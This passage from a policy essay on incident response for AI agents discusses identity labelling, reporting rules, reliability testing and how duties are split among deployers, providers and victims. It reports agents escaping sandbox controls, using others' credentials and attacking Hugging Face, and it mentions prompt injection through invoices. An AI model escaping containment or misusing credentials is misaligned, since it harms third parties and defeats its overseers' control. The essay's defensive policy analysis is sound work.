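Two companies whose agents deal with each other regularly could fill much of this gap by contract. Each would treat the other agent's messages as untrusted, limit what its own agent sends and accepts, and name someone who can stop its agent when the other company asks. The furniture company could sign such a contract with its main timber supplier, but not with every firm that emails it an invoice. With those other firms, it has to rely on the limits it sets for its own agent.

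### Finding out whose agent it was

Parnes's objection on behalf of victims is strongest when they don't know whose agent attacked them. Figures from Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots and fraud, suggest that victims often couldn't find out. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, Stojan (2026) reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions the company judged legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

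Arkose benefits from concern about anonymous agents, and it used its own software to classify sessions as legitimate. But its figures also count against blocking every agent without a verified identity. Arkose judged 77.4% of all agent sessions legitimate, and a business that adopted such a block would turn away legitimate sessions equal to about 76% of all agent sessions (0.774 × 0.977).

It would be better if operators labelled their agents' traffic with a contact address and businesses gave labelled agents more access than anonymous ones. The software around the agent has to add the label, because a model could leave it out or make one up. Labels would help when an honest operator's agent goes wrong in ordinary use, but not against fraudsters, who would leave the label off or copy somebody else's. They might well have failed in July, when OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their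 internet access and used other people's credentials.

The government could help in those cases by matching reports from victims with reports from operators. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for its May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that they can learn from each other. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. A victim also needs a prompt warning addressed to it, and an operator could take part in both activities without giving one.

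The United States is still working on mandatory reporting for cyberattacks in general. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported the September target. But *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November.

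CISA has added details from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to its incident form. Those details describe how an intruder behaved, which may be the same whether the intruder was a person, a fraudster's agent or a runaway agent. The duty to report an incident within 72 hours falls on the organisation that suffers it, so if an agent attacks a power company, the company has to report the attack, but the agent's operator may not have to.

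*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require AI providers to set out in advance why their systems don't endanger national security, and to treat any event that weakens one of those claims as an incident. Providers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and would have the authority to investigate the cause.

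This definition doesn't depend on the cause or on whether anyone was harmed, which could have made a large difference in the July intrusion. If the notice period had started only when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the notice would have come a week after the attack ended. But an internal team saw agents on the internet in late May. If OpenAI had claimed that agents in its tests couldn't reach it, that discovery would have counted as an incident about six weeks before the attack.

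For this to work, the proposal would have to cover internal testing too. It requires such claims before a provider releases a system to the public, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that ran most of the attacking agents. A provider could also avoid reports by claiming very little, so the agency would need some say over which claims a provider has to make.

### Evidence that the controls work

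Nobody has measured how well most of the recommended controls work, and the frameworks sometimes disagree about them. The May guidance accepts agreement between several agents as a safeguard when the stakes are moderate, but *AI Security Priorities* advises against relying on it because agents trained on similar data may share blind spots. A direct test would measure how often a second agent approves an action after an attack has fooled the first.

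Respondents to CAISI's request wanted shared tools for this work. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Google asked for benchmarks specific to agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the existing numbered catalogue of ordinary software flaws. Princeton's filing argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, well above what agents achieve.

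Supporting figures like those takes a great many tests. If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a company with 20,000 invoices a year, a 1% failure rate means 200 failures. By the same reasoning, a claim of 99.9% reliability requires about 3,000 clean runs, and a claim of 99.999% requires about 300,000. These run counts are enough only if the tests resemble the real work, and an attacker looks for inputs that the testers didn't try.

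A company can still learn a lot from a few hundred runs if it tests for both attacks on the agent and attacks by it. *AI Security Priorities* proposes benchmarks for resistance to prompt injection and for an agent's tendency to attack when a task becomes difficult. The furniture company, or more realistically the firm that sells it the agent, could run both kinds of test on the complete system, with its real permissions and a simulated bank and suppliers. In some runs, an invoice would contain hostile instructions. In others, there would be no attacker, but a delivery note would be missing and an old email would contain a supplier's password.

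The testers would count both what reached the simulated suppliers and what the company lost. They would then repeat the runs with each control switched off in turn, because a control that makes no difference in either set is probably not worth keeping. The simulation would have to be properly sealed, unlike OpenAI's test environment.

Such tests will leave blanks, and companies shouldn't treat a blank as evidence of safety. Baek and colleagues record which kinds of agent researchers have tried each attack on, and they caution that a missing entry doesn't mean the attack can't happen to that kind of agent.

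### Who would do what

Existing frameworks rarely spread duties over everyone involved. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework that follows SP 800-61, distinguishes the responsibilities of providers and consumers of AI. A timber merchant who receives fraudulent emails from the furniture company's agent is neither, so a combined framework needs more roles. In the table below, the deployer is an operator that uses an agent in its everyday work:

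| Duty | Main responsibility | Help from others |
|---|---|---|
| List the agent as both asset and possible attacker | Deployer | The model provider supplies results on hacking and uninstructed actions |
| Limit harm to outsiders | Deployer | The firm that sells the agent builds in the limits |
| Refuse plainly harmful requests and watch accounts for misuse | Model provider | Victims and government report suspicious activity |
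| Test in both directions | Model provider for the model, deployer for the complete agent | Government publishes common test methods |
| Start an incident record | Whoever notices first | Government sets the format |
| Warn affected third parties | Deployer | The model provider does so if it can't reach the deployer |
| Match unexplained attacks with runaway agents | Government | Victims, deployers and model providers send reports |
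| Maintain ordinary defences and limit requests from unknown agents | Potential victim | Government warns of current attacks |

A model provider that tests its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, has the deployer's duties as well as its own.

The deployer has the most responsibility because it chooses what the agent can reach. Security executives quoted in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) concluded from this year's escapes that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. But a deployer such as a furniture maker can't evaluate a language model for hidden tendencies, so the provider has to supply the results of such evaluations.

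No framework can usefully assign duties to fraudsters who deploy agents, so part of the deployer's responsibility shifts to the model's provider or, if the fraudsters downloaded the model, to their potential victims and the government. The basic measures in CISA's alert matter most when the model has been downloaded.

Governments may also have to decide who gets the most capable models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a filing to CAISI from a US think tank, proposes a standard framework for giving different groups different access to advanced hacking abilities. It also proposes a technical design for overseeing agents while they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents. The first proposal mainly concerns attackers who run their own agents, and the second would also help with hijacking and uninstructed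 actions. A common standard for access might have saved Hugging Face's responders from having to switch models in July.

The duty to warn is the weakest part of this division. A company that tells 400 suppliers about fraudulent emails admits a failure, and may lose customers or face claims for damages. If the duty is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to ignore it. A legal duty would be more dependable, but it would need a threshold so that suppliers don't receive a formal notice about every misdirected email.

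### One framework or several

Xu and colleagues make the broadest argument for treating the two directions together. They describe research on protecting agents and research on using agents in cybersecurity as parts of a cycle. Better agents make better defenders and attackers, which increases the need to secure the agents. Agents used for defense then collect data on real attacks, which developers can use to make models more robust. Security teams can also apply the methods they use on other systems to agents.

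Xu and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied threats to agents separately from the use of agents in cybersecurity. Of the six earlier surveys of agents they compare, five covered only threats to agents and defences against them, and one covered only the use of agents in cybersecurity. They claim to have written the first systematic review of both, but this is doubtful because Chhabra and colleagues had already put both in one classification in 2025. Xu and colleagues also rate research on interactions among several agents as much less mature than research on protecting individual models, which fits the frameworks' gap on interactions between different companies' agents.

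The cycle is a good reason for researchers to read each other's work, but a weaker one for companies to follow one large framework, because the two kinds of work can benefit each other without sharing a document. A joint framework also wouldn't remove the cycle's harmful effects. For example, injection-resistant models would still protect attackers' agents.

A single framework would have to serve people with different jobs. The executives in Alspach's article see lessons in the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but accept that the incidents may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced models for hacking ability. A hospital's network staff can read CISA's ten actions in a few minutes and start work. They would gain nothing from a chapter on copies of model weights, and might stop reading before they reached the advice on updates.

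Specialised documents are also easier to keep current. The names of attack toolkits change within months, while the principle of least privilege has lasted for decades. A publisher that put both in one document would have to revise it constantly or let parts of it go out of date. With separate documents, a company can add a supplement without replacing the rest. ENISA's framework from June 2023, for example, has a layer for ordinary computer security and another for threats to machine learning, but no guidance on prompt injection. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* treats it as a baseline that needs a supplement on agents.

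US policy already favours this approach. The government's AI Action Plan, cited in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI to existing incident response standards. NIST intends its taxonomy to provide a common language for other standards. The October practices refer to parts of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework by code, so a security team that already follows PR.AA-05, the part on access permissions, can see that limiting an agent's access falls under it.

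Shared terms and cross-references would solve some of the problems. Shared terms could settle what "adversarial source" and "rogue agent" mean, and a common incident record would be a modest addition. But shared terms and cross-references wouldn't make anyone responsible for warning a supplier or show whether a control works. Cross-references also help only if people add them, and CISA's alert doesn't refer to the October practices.

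It is probably better to keep separate documents with a common core. The core would contain the definitions, the incident record, the duties to third parties and a procedure for the first hours of any incident involving an agent. An operator would stop the agent, save the logs and warn anyone the agent had contacted or attacked before working out the cause. It could then turn to the specialised advice on hijacking or uninstructed actions. A victim would start by blocking the intruder and reporting it, whoever had sent it. NIST's planned update of SP 800-61 would be a sensible place for this procedure, because security teams use that guide for other incidents.
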